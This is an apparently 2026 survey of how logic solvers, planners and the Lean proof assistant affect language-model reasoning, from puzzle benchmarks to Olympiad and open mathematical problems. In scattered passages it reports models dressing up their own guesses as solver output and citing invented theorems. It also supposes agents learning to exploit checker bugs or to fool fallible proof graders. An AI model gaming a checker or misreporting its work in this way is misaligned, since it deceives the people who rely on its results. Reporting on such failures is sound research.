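Zebra puzzles are different because they need search. With four houses and four features there are 24⁴, or about 330,000, possible arrangements, and with six of each there are about 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the public ranking for these puzzles, solved 62.5% with three houses and three features, 10% with four of each, and none with six of each. GPT-4o with Python and an example solved 87.5%, 75% and 12.5% for the same three sizes.

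The program's scores also fall as the puzzles grow, partly because larger puzzles have more clues to translate. If a model translates each clue correctly 98% of the time, it gets all 20 clues in a puzzle right only 67% of the time.

Much of the gain depended on the example. Prolog raised GPT-4o's overall score on the puzzles by 31 points with the example, but by less than one point without it. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that did part of the reasoning themselves and skipped steps. The example taught it to state the clues and leave the rest to the solver. The chain-of-thought runs had no example, so the comparison slightly favors Prolog, but one example would hardly have closed a gap of more than 40 points.

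With Python and an example, CodeLlama-13B also improved from 22.1% to 38.9% on GSM8K, and it solved 35.2% of the zebra puzzles, more than GPT-4o did alone. It writes Python well, which may be why it did better with solvers than the small models in Xu and colleagues' study.

### Facts that nobody writes down

The solver did worst on EntailmentBank, at 27.4% against 81.8%. He and Wang tested only Prolog there, and without an example, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap. But they also traced the gap partly to ordinary language leaving out facts that the reader already knows, and an example may not fix that.

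*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's workbook. In the text, the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter. The question is whether the coat turns white because white absorbs sunlight and is warmer. A person knows that white surfaces reflect light and answers no. A solver returns "unknown", even if the translation into logic is perfect, because nothing in the text is about reflection.

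Their system has the language model supply the missing facts. The solver first lists everything that follows from the text. The model then suggests a rule that starts from something on the list, such as "if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun", and judges whether the rule is common sense and relevant. If so, the solver adds the rule and tries again. In the fox example, three added rules are enough to reject the claim. But the answer now depends on the model's common sense being right, so it loses much of the certainty that made the solver attractive.

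Other designs leave less of the work to the solver. *Leibniz* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates the problem into logic but has language models apply the rules, because a small translation error can ruin an external solver's answer. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the model make one claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is the cat". A program checks each claim against the earlier ones, adds the facts they imply, and can suggest which unknown to settle next.

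SymStep solved 34 of 35 zebra puzzles with Claude Haiku, which solved none by itself. That score of zero is hard to believe, because nine of the puzzles had just two houses and three features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every puzzle of that size in He and Wang's comparison. Usmanova and colleagues admit that their program for reading answers failed on another model's unaided output, and it may have failed on Haiku's too. In their ablation on six puzzles, SymStep's suggestions alone led to a perfect score, while checking alone led to 72%, because the model rarely contradicted itself but often got stuck.

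### FOLIO after repairs

FOLIO is a standard test of first-order reasoning. Each item has premises and a conclusion in English, which people have also translated into first-order logic. The conclusion is true if it follows from the premises, false if they contradict it, and uncertain otherwise.

Some of the labels and formulas are wrong. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) ran the theorem prover Vampire on the formulas. Even though human translators had written them, only 154 of the 203 items in the validation set (76%) gave the expected label. Language models then looked for mistakes in the other items, such as unbalanced brackets, misspellings and different names for the same thing, and tried to correct them until the prover gave the expected label. This fixed ten items and left 39 for people to review.

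Ni and colleagues used the repaired set to compare two agents, both based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One used chain-of-thought reasoning. The other wrote a Z3 program, with up to three attempts to repair it, and took its answer from the solver.

| Correct label | Items | Chain of thought | With Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 65 | 66 |
| False | 61 | 27 | 47 |
| Uncertain | 69 | 58 | 63 |
| All | 203 | 150 (73.9%) | 176 (86.7%) |

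The solver added almost 13 points, and 20 of the 26 extra correct answers were on items labelled "false". The unaided model did well on the other two labels, so it may have had trouble distinguishing "false" from "uncertain" rather than with deduction in general. If so, a clearer prompt might have recovered some of the difference. Naming the type of reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on the original FOLIO by 12 points, nearly as much as the solver raised Gemini's here. The score also includes 39 items that nobody had managed to repair, more than the 26-answer difference between the agents.

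### Reasoning models solve while they translate

For reasoning models, the most direct comparison is a 2025 study by Amonkar and colleagues. They gave six models, four of them reasoning models (including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1), 100 problems in each of four tasks: planning trips, planning meetings with friends, finding a slot in people's calendars, and solving zebra puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in plain Python or for Z3, which they could revise up to five times if it failed. Answering directly worked better in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a task, and in four of the eight pairings for the two models without long chains of thought.

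Translation didn't handle larger problems better either. In 10 of 12 cases, Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Plain Python also did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings, perhaps because models have seen far more Python in training. So when a program does help a reasoning model, ordinary code may be enough.

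The models also did much of the solver's work. Amonkar and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three newer reasoning models that were told only to translate. In 85% of the attempts, the model tried out values in its chain of thought before writing the program, and in 77% it worked out a complete answer. This used about a quarter of its reasoning tokens. Most of the programs then computed the answer again from the constraints.

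About 9% of the programs took at least part of the answer from the chain of thought, and 47 simply printed it. The output of such a program looks like a solver's result but is no more reliable than the model's own reasoning. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed an answer was correct, while about a third of those that searched for an answer were.

To stop this, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in two of the tasks with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. The model could no longer solve the problem in advance, and it used 97% fewer tokens trying. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is small enough to be chance. The model's own solving had evidently added little to the translation and the program.

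### Classical planners

A classical planner is a solver that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It usually reads two files in a language called PDDL. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. For a warehouse robot, it might include the rule that the robot can lift a crate only if nothing is on top of it. The problem file lists the objects, their starting positions, and the goal.

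Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested this on problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plan itself, it succeeded at most 20% of the time with 30 blocks. When it translated the English description into a problem file for a planner, it scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. But Jiang and colleagues gave the model the domain file, and the planner ran out of time on the larger problems. They scored those by comparing the model's file with a correct one, so the 100% includes problems for which the planner produced no plan.

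A one-sentence description can also require a huge file. Describing 10,000 blocks, for example, can take tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues had the model write a Python program that generates the file instead, and the strongest models then stayed accurate at every size in their main tests. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model writes the domain file as well, but the method handles only worlds where the agent can see everything and every action has a predictable result, conditions that few real warehouses meet.

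Planners also need accurate rules. In *NeSyPr* (2025), by Choi, Kim and Woo, a small language model learned from a planner's plans and then acted without the planner. The model succeeded more often than the planner on new tasks where conditions changed.

Language models have very quickly become better at planning without help. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and gave them to language models as PDDL files, so nothing needed translating. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

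| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 23 |
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 |
| Transport | 30 | 33 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |
| All | 245 | 234 |

Replacing the meaningful names with random strings lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's total only to 231, so the model wasn't relying mainly on the meanings of words like "truck."

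Gemini 3.1 Pro did better here than Gemini 3 Flash, which failed at 30 blocks, even though some of these Blocksworld tasks had hundreds. It is a stronger model, and its prompt included two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It also often put all the blocks on the table and then built the stacks, a simple method that works for any number of blocks. An agent that knows a method like this may need very little search, even when the number of possible plans is enormous.

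### Which problems still gain

The planning results give bounds on how much a planner adds as models improve. An agent with both a language model and Scorpion Maidu could try each and keep any plan that passes the check, so in each domain it would solve at least as many tasks as the better of the two. The planner would add at least 214 tasks to the 20 that GPT-4.1 solves alone, and at least 34 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245, for a total of at least 279. It can't add more than 107 to Gemini's total, because in some domains few tasks remain unsolved and in others the planner solves few. The gain therefore at least halves from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is still at least 14% of what Gemini solves alone.

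Most of the planner's remaining lead is in domains like Rovers and Miconic, where its search finds plans that the model misses. Planners also remain clearly ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan, because the agent must then rule out any shorter one. They need far less computing power too, and can solve some tasks in seconds on a single processor, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

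For problems in ordinary English, the translation into logic also has to be right. A solver is most likely to help when a problem states all its constraints plainly and needs more search than the model can reliably do alone, as large zebra puzzles did for GPT-4o. On problems that take only a few steps or depend on unstated common sense, a solver helps little and can make results much worse.

Better models also translate better, which raises t, so the gain from a solver needn't shrink steadily. On puzzles of a fixed size it must eventually shrink, because the unaided score approaches 100%. On larger puzzles it may grow for a while, as it did when models first became good enough to write valid programs. None of these studies tests every generation of models, up to the strongest of late 2026, on the same problems with and without a solver, so nobody has measured how fast the point where a solver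 starts to help is moving.

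## Checking proofs by machine: formal and informal routes in mathematics

A proof assistant such as Lean, unlike a solver, only checks what the agent has written, so an agent can do mathematics with or without one. Research groups have tried both approaches on the same kinds of problem, which makes mathematics the best place to study what a formal checker adds.

### How a checker produces reward

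A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean shows the goals that remain. Suppose an agent has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9, for example).

1. The agent tries a tactic that does plain arithmetic. Lean returns an error, and the goal stays open.
2. The agent asks for induction on n. Lean replaces the goal with two new ones: the claim holds for n = 0, and if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1.
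3. A simplifying tactic closes the goal for n = 0, because both sides are 0.
4. For the other goal, the agent rewrites the sum of the first n + 1 odd numbers as n² + (2n + 1).
5. An algebra tactic shows that this equals (n + 1)². No goals remain, and Lean accepts the proof.

The agent chooses each tactic, and Lean determines its effect. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the reward in such training is typically a yes or no on the completed proof. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, use a finer-grained reward: the negative of the number of tactics on the longest path through the proof. In this example, that path consists of induction, rewriting and algebra, so the reward is −3. The n = 0 branch is shorter, so it does not lower the reward. Counting only the longest path encourages the agent to split problems into parts.

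Accepted proofs then become training data. The example has four useful tactics, and each one gives the network a goal, a tactic that worked on it, and the number of steps left in the proof. The network learns from these to suggest tactics and to estimate how far a goal is from being proved. The agent uses both skills to guide a tree search. It needs only one successful tactic for each goal, but it must prove every new goal that the tactic produces.

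Kripner and Straka's system practises most on theorems it can prove some of the time, since it learns little from those it always or never proves. It also cleans its own data by deleting a step from a finished proof and using Lean to check whether the rest still works. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, without anyone having to read them.

Logic has much the same role here as in Christiano's proposal, where it scores the reasoning.

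### AlphaProof

NanoProof is an open, much smaller rebuild of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A chess program can play an unlimited number of games, but a theorem prover needs theorems to work on, and people had written fairly little mathematics in Lean.

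Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one, and every proof that Lean accepted made it more likely to use the tactics in that proof again.

Mistranslation does much less harm in AlphaProof's practice problems than it did with solvers. If the translator drops the word "positive" from a problem about positive whole numbers, the problem changes and the new statement may be false, but AlphaProof can still practise by proving or disproving it. An error matters a great deal in a problem that someone wants solved, and people translated the 2024 contest problems by hand.

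AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, trained on the proofs it found, and returned to the original, repeating this until it found a full solution. For a problem about all whole numbers, a variation might restrict the claim to even numbers.

Demski proposed that an agent practise on invented puzzles, but left open how it would pick relevant ones. AlphaProof avoids this difficulty by starting from the problem it has to solve. Someone still has to supply that problem, and the method is slow.

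### Three Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants six problems a year, each worth seven points, and two sessions of four and a half hours to write their proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system that combines a language model with a symbolic engine, solved a fourth within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Together, the two systems scored one point less than a gold medal required.

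A year later Google DeepMind (2025) entered a version of Gemini Deep Think that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Olympiad's graders marked its work, and The Decoder notes that the model had no external tools. OpenAI tested an experimental model in the same way, but outside the official process. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

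By 2026, perfect scores at the maths Olympiad had become common. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote was the first to achieve one in the official process. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and then had a fixed period to answer, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Huawei's system and seven of the 666 human contestants also scored the full 42 points.

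Agents working in Lean solved all six problems too. One of them, AxiomProver from the startup Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) also solved all six, using general-purpose language models and Axiom's published Lean versions of the problems.

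| Year | System | Result | Time or cost | Who translated the problems | Proofs written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Minutes to three days per problem | People | Formal languages, including Lean |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Nobody | Ordinary language |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Nobody | Ordinary language |
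| 2026 | AxiomProver | 6 of 6 problems | Not reported | The system itself | Lean |
| 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 problems | About $8 per problem | Axiom Math | Lean |

The 2025 results count against one strong form of the case for logic, the claim that long, careful proofs need a formal checker at every step. A model with no tools wrote five such proofs in nine hours. Google DeepMind also gained seven points, and saved days of computing, in the year it dropped Lean.

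But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formal reasoning, because Gemini was a year newer, the problems were different, and nobody entered the same model with Lean. In 2026 both kinds of system reached the maximum score, so the contest can no longer show an advantage for either. The contest has also been a popular subject for bets, but a bet on the score alone wouldn't test whether formal logic helps.

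Those who favour logic can reply that the 2025 models may have learned to reason from verifiable rewards, which a program can compute without human judgement. If so, exact checking helped train them before the contest. This is plausible, because Wang and colleagues' small model also got better at mathematics when it was rewarded for correct answers to logic problems.

The reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because many verifiable rewards involve no formal logic. Comparing a final answer with an answer key uses no rules of inference, and neither does running a coding agent's tests. Olympiad solutions are proofs, which an answer key can't grade, so the companies may well have used some method of grading whole proofs. Outsiders don't know whether that method was Lean, in which case formal logic deserves part of the credit, or another language model reading the proofs, in which case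 it deserves none.

### Why exact checking could help find a proof

Suppose a model's attempts at a hard theorem are correct 2% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A correct attempt is useful only if we can identify it. We can do that by checking the attempts in Lean, but a reader who makes mistakes may not identify it correctly.

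Suppose one language model writes proofs and another checks them, accepting every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. If two of 100 attempts are correct, the checker will accept those two and about five wrong ones, so most of the proofs it accepts are wrong. On an easy problem, where half of the 100 attempts are correct, it accepts 50 correct proofs and two or three wrong ones, so its approval is good evidence that a proof is correct. On a problem where one attempt in 1,000 is correct, it accepts about 50 wrong proofs for each correct one.

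An exact checker such as Lean helps most where correct proofs are rare. This would explain why models can solve Olympiad problems without Lean but might still gain from it on open problems. The same holds in training, where a model rewarded by a fallible reader can learn to write proofs that fool the reader.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, several independent readings can make an informal check much stricter, although readings by the same model tend to share mistakes. Second, the model has to write its proofs in Lean, which takes many more steps than ordinary prose. If that lowers its success rate from 2% to 0.02%, 100 attempts will probably produce no proof that Lean accepts.

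Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, give some evidence of how fallible the readers are. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes draft proofs in Lean, marking any claim it has not proved yet with the word "sorry". Lean can only accept or reject a finished proof, so another language model ranks the unfinished drafts by how promising they look.

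Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-ranked drafts for problems the system failed to solve. Often nearly all the difficulty was in one unproved claim that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other drafts relied on claims that the model described as known theorems from the literature but had in fact invented. The ranking model had only ranked these drafts above others, not checked them as proofs. In ordinary prose, a phrase like "by a standard result" could have hidden either gap, while Lean kept both marked as open.

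### Experiments that remove parts of the system

AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Its work on one of them, number 125, shows how a checker can help find a proof.

Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. The model guessed that they don't and wrote a draft that rested on four unproved claims. It sent these to AlphaProof, which proved three. The model judged the fourth too big to handle in one piece and split it into a claim about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and a claim about gaps between the sums at those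 sizes. AlphaProof then proved all the claims.

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to know which parts of their system mattered. They took away AlphaProof, and also the pool of ranked drafts, leaving Gemini to write Lean and read the error messages. This basic version solved all nine problems as well, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. (They tested it only on the nine problems that the full system had already solved, so it could not have come out ahead.)

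Moalla and colleagues went further in the same direction with h1, in which a general-purpose language model edits a file containing the theorem. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns the errors and open goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks that the statement hasn't changed and that the proof is complete. If the program rejects it, the model continues in a fresh context with a summary of its progress, until it succeeds or the money runs out. One successful attempt took 1,123 of these rounds.

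On 672 problems from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, h1 solved 598 with a cheap open-weight model. A more elaborate system, which assigns the parts of a proof to separate agents, had solved 597 with the same model but cost about a third more per problem. *h1* presents this as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson, and the evidence fits, since much of the structure people designed around language models to prove theorems turned out to be unnecessary. *OEIS Open* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 492 conjectures about number sequences, three newer general-purpose models resolved between 22% and 30%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost.

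The lesson doesn't extend to Lean, which h1 uses more heavily than its rivals do. Several comparisons measure how much the model's access to it matters:

| Change | Test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All Lean tools, against no way to search the library, look up definitions or try out fragments | 100 Putnam problems | 69 against 49 |
| The same | 100 graduate algebra problems | 63 against 49 |
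| Small edits with feedback after each, against rewriting the whole proof after each round of feedback | 100 Putnam problems | 69 against 18 |
| h1, against a general coding agent with the same Lean tools | 100 graduate algebra problems | 83 against 73 |
| h1, against the coding agent with only its own tools | 100 graduate algebra problems | 83 against 63 |

The systems in the comparison between 69 and 18 differ in several ways, so the timing of the feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For example, 42% of the weaker system's failed compilations stopped because it tried to load a part of the library that doesn't exist, an error that h1 makes impossible. The coding agent did worse partly because it could give up or stop without asking for a final check, whereas in h1 a rejected proof always leads to another round.

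Lean checked the final proof in all of these experiments, so they measure what helps a model write Lean. A model that has to write Lean will naturally do better when it can see Lean's error messages. None of the experiments tested whether the same model, with the same budget but no checker, would find as many correct proofs in ordinary language. Someone would have to grade those proofs, which takes a lot of work on hard problems and is the reason for using Lean.

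### Research results in 2026

During 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and many of the proofs came with a Lean version. Lean's role varied considerably.

| Result | Source of the proof | What Lean did |
|---|---|---|
| Several Erdős problems, January | GPT-5.2 Pro | Certified the proofs after another system, Aristotle, had formalised them |
| Unit distance problem, May | A general-purpose OpenAI model | Mathematicians checked the proof instead |
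| Nine Erdős problems, May | AlphaProof Nexus | Checked drafts throughout the search |
| Ten open problems, August | OpenAI's Astra | Certified all ten proofs |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Certified the proof by the day of the announcement |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Andrew Wiles, 1995 | Checked each part of the new formal version |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. So a general reasoning model can make an important discovery that people then verify in the traditional way.

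It's harder to tell what Lean contributed to OpenAI's August and September results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records Lean certificates for all ten of the August problems. The agents also proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in this result. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) highlights that OpenAI posted the Lean proof together with the readable one, even though formalising a proof was extremely tedious until very recently. Such same-day certificates show that formalisation has become fast, but not whether the agents used Lean to test ideas during their search or translated a finished argument at the end.

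The case of Fermat's Last Theorem is much clearer, because the proof already existed. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him a year to repair. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents translate a simplified version of the finished proof into Lean. The agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 100,000 for every page of Wiles's 129-page proof. Many of those lines formalise background mathematics that no one had yet put into Lean.

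Kevin Buzzard, who started a project in 2024 to do the same work by hand over several years, called it an extraordinary achievement of formalisation, but also said that it "tells us nothing about mathematics", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem since 1995. The gain is in trust and in the prospect that computers could check the rest of the literature.

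### What a Lean certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that Lean has no bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. The developers have since fixed it. Kripner and Straka also found that the program connecting their agent to Lean had let invalid proofs through, and they now export each finished proof and check it separately. Such bugs are a bigger danger with trained agents than with human mathematicians, who have no wish to exploit them. An agent that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof may find a bug by accident and then learn to exploit it.

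Errors in the formal statement are more common. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a public collection of formalised conjectures, it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes that mathematicians proved two decades ago. The formal version left out one of the theorem's conditions. AlphaProof Nexus exposed a similar error in Erdős problem 125. The original wording did not specify which kind of "density" was meant, and the system found a proof for an unintended kind. After people corrected the statement, the system also solved the intended problem.

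To reduce this risk on number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues had the agent first prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. In the Fermat project, a program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's public library. Such checks work well for a famous theorem with a short statement, but less well for a new conjecture that only a few people understand.

A certificate also can't show that a result is new, only that it is true. It therefore can't resolve doubts over whether AI systems had proved certain results or merely retrieved them, although *LeanMarathon* (2026) calls this "exactly what a formal proof settles". One of the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out. A model might have remembered the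 solution, and Lean would still accept it.

### The price of a result

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most mathematics, but that has changed. With GPT-5.5 and a few repeated attempts, h1 solved all 672 Putnam problems in Lean, at an estimated cost of $18 each.

Open problems cost far more, mainly because most attempts fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI systems attempted 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and every solution had to be formally verified. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. If Astra used the full budget on every problem, its two solutions cost 68 × $300 = $20,400, or about $10,000 each. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, but Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company didn't say how many other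 problems it had spent that much on without success.

These prices don't show how much the formal part adds. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same problems both formally and informally, and including the cost of checking the informal proofs. People's time could easily be the largest cost, since a referee who spends a month on one difficult proof costs more than several of the computer runs described here.

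### From trust to discovery

The closest thing to a comparison on open problems comes from two Google DeepMind systems. AlphaProof Nexus, which works in Lean, solved nine of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%). Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language, solved four of 700 (0.6%) by itself. Lean may have contributed to the difference, but the problem sets, underlying models and agent designs also differed. The 353 problems had also already been formalised, and this selection may favour problems with simple statements.

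Anthropic reports that many of its recent results were developed in Lean and in ordinary language at the same time, and that writing Lean "seems to help Claude prove novel results". Claude appears to use partial formal proofs to test a hypothesis before relying on it, much as it would run a numerical simulation. If so, Lean helps Claude discover results, whereas most people value it for making proofs trustworthy. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Lean helps or how well Claude does without it, so for now this is a developer's impression of its own model.

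In very long arguments, being able to trust earlier results may still help agents discover proofs. The Fermat proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents constantly built on theorems that other agents had proved. If each theorem had been correct with probability 0.9999 and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were correct would have been about 5%. With Lean, an agent could use another's theorem without rereading its proof. Early attempts still failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after they began to work from a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

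Human mathematicians manage without such a guarantee. A theorem is often true even when its proof contains a mistake, and someone can repair the proof later, as happened with the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Large teams of agents might learn to work this way. If they do, how much they need a checker will depend on how quickly unnoticed mistakes accumulate as their proofs get longer. Nobody has published a measurement of this for teams working only in ordinary language.

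## Why the prediction is hard to make precise

Someone who predicted in 2023 that adding first-order logic to a learning agent would give large capability gains would have needed to specify what counts as adding logic, which agent to compare with, and how big the gain had to be. Without those details, later results don't settle the prediction. A supporter could point to GPT-4o, which doubled its score on ProofWriter's artificial puzzles when it had a solver, and a sceptic could point to Gemini Deep Think, which did better at the Olympiad without Lean than Google DeepMind's systems had done with it a year earlier.

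### What "adding" can mean

An engineer could add logic to the warehouse agent in at least five ways. They could build in a fixed module that chooses the robot's actions by rules, give the agent the Z3 solver as a tool, or have a checker reject bad plans. They could also train the network on logic problems and change nothing else. Or they could reward correct results, without ever showing the network a formula, until it learns to write out valid steps.

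The same experiment can support either side, depending on what counts as adding formal logic. For example, training on logic made Wang and colleagues' model better at mathematics and science. This is a gain from adding logic if training data count. If only a logical component of the running agent counts, the experiment shows a network learning to reason without one, as the sceptics expected.

The term "first-order" is also imprecise. Lean uses a higher-order logic, zebra puzzles need only propositional logic, and a Python program that solves them by trying every arrangement of houses uses no logical language. Counting only first-order systems would exclude most of the evidence from mathematics, while counting any exact program would mean that ordinary coding agents have had logic for years.

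### Which agent to compare with

In Kimura and colleagues' coin game, the agent with first-order rules finished 0.96 ahead of the network that read the game's text, but only 0.03 ahead of the network that received the same facts the rules used. The larger figure includes the benefit of having those facts. Someone might reasonably count that benefit as part of adding logic, since the facts are already in logical form.

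The baseline also improves over time. A classical planner, for example, can add much less to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to GPT-4.1. A prediction about GPT-4.1 will stay true or false, but soon nobody will use that agent. If the prediction is instead about the best agent available, it changes every year, and its success in one year is little evidence that it will hold in the next.

It's also increasingly hard to find an agent without logic. A current coding agent can install the logic solver Z3 by itself, so researchers have to take this ability away to create a baseline. Cutting off the internet isn't enough, because the agent can write a small solver. Forbidding it to run any code would work, but it would also stop the agent from doing arithmetic or testing its programs, so the measured benefit of logic would include the benefit of being able to run code at all.

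### How large is "large"?

Here are some invented results for a warehouse agent that plans deliveries. The scores are the percentage of orders it plans correctly.

| Agent | Short orders | Long orders | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model alone | 60% | 10% | 1 cent |
| 2025 model with solver | 85% | 40% | 2 cents |
| 2026 model alone | 94% | 50% | 4 cents |
| 2026 model with solver | 96% | 70% | 6 cents |

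The solver raises the 2025 model's score on long orders by 30 points and the 2026 model's score on short ones by only two, but it cuts the error rate by a third in both cases, from 90% to 60% and from 6% to 4%. Two points can matter a lot in practice. If a shift consists of 20 short orders and mistakes are independent, the 2026 model completes 29% of shifts without a mistake on its own and 44% with the solver.

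The choice of measure can reverse a trend. On long orders, the gain shrinks from 30 points to 20 between the two models, so a sceptic can say that logic is becoming less useful. But the share of errors that the solver removes grows from 33% to 40%, so a supporter can say the opposite.

Other people would look for less computation, faster learning, or tasks that the agent couldn't do at all before. In the coin game, the rules had a large early lead over the network with the same facts, but it had almost disappeared by the end of training. Such a lead is a large gain when training time is short but hardly any gain otherwise.

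The original sentence could stand for any of these claims about the table:

- **True:** "The solver removes at least a third of the 2026 model's errors on long orders." It removes 40% of them.
- **False:** "The solver adds at least ten points to the 2026 model's score on both short and long orders." It adds only two on short ones.
- **Undecided:** "On long orders, the 2026 model with the solver scores at least ten points more than the same model spending the same amount alone." The model spent four cents alone and six with the solver. With two more cents for thinking, it might have reached 65% or stayed at 50%.

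The false claim becomes true if we replace "2026" with "2025". Someone who had made the vague prediction and their opponent could each choose among these claims after seeing the table.

### What a general theory predicts in advance

To choose a claim beforehand, supporters need a reason to expect a gain of 10 points rather than 2 or 50, and the arguments for adding logic don't provide one. Demski wrote that he was "not formulating a precise learning-theoretic conjecture" when he proposed that agents practise on invented puzzles.

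Christiano tried to define success. He wanted a system to solve logical problems stated explicitly as well as it solves them implicitly while learning from reward. For example, if the robot can plan a route around blocked aisles, it should also solve the same puzzle when someone writes it as formulas. In the Arbital essay, he calls such standards "very imprecise" because it's unclear when a task implicitly requires logic. The robot may have remembered a route that happened to be open instead of reasoning about the aisles.

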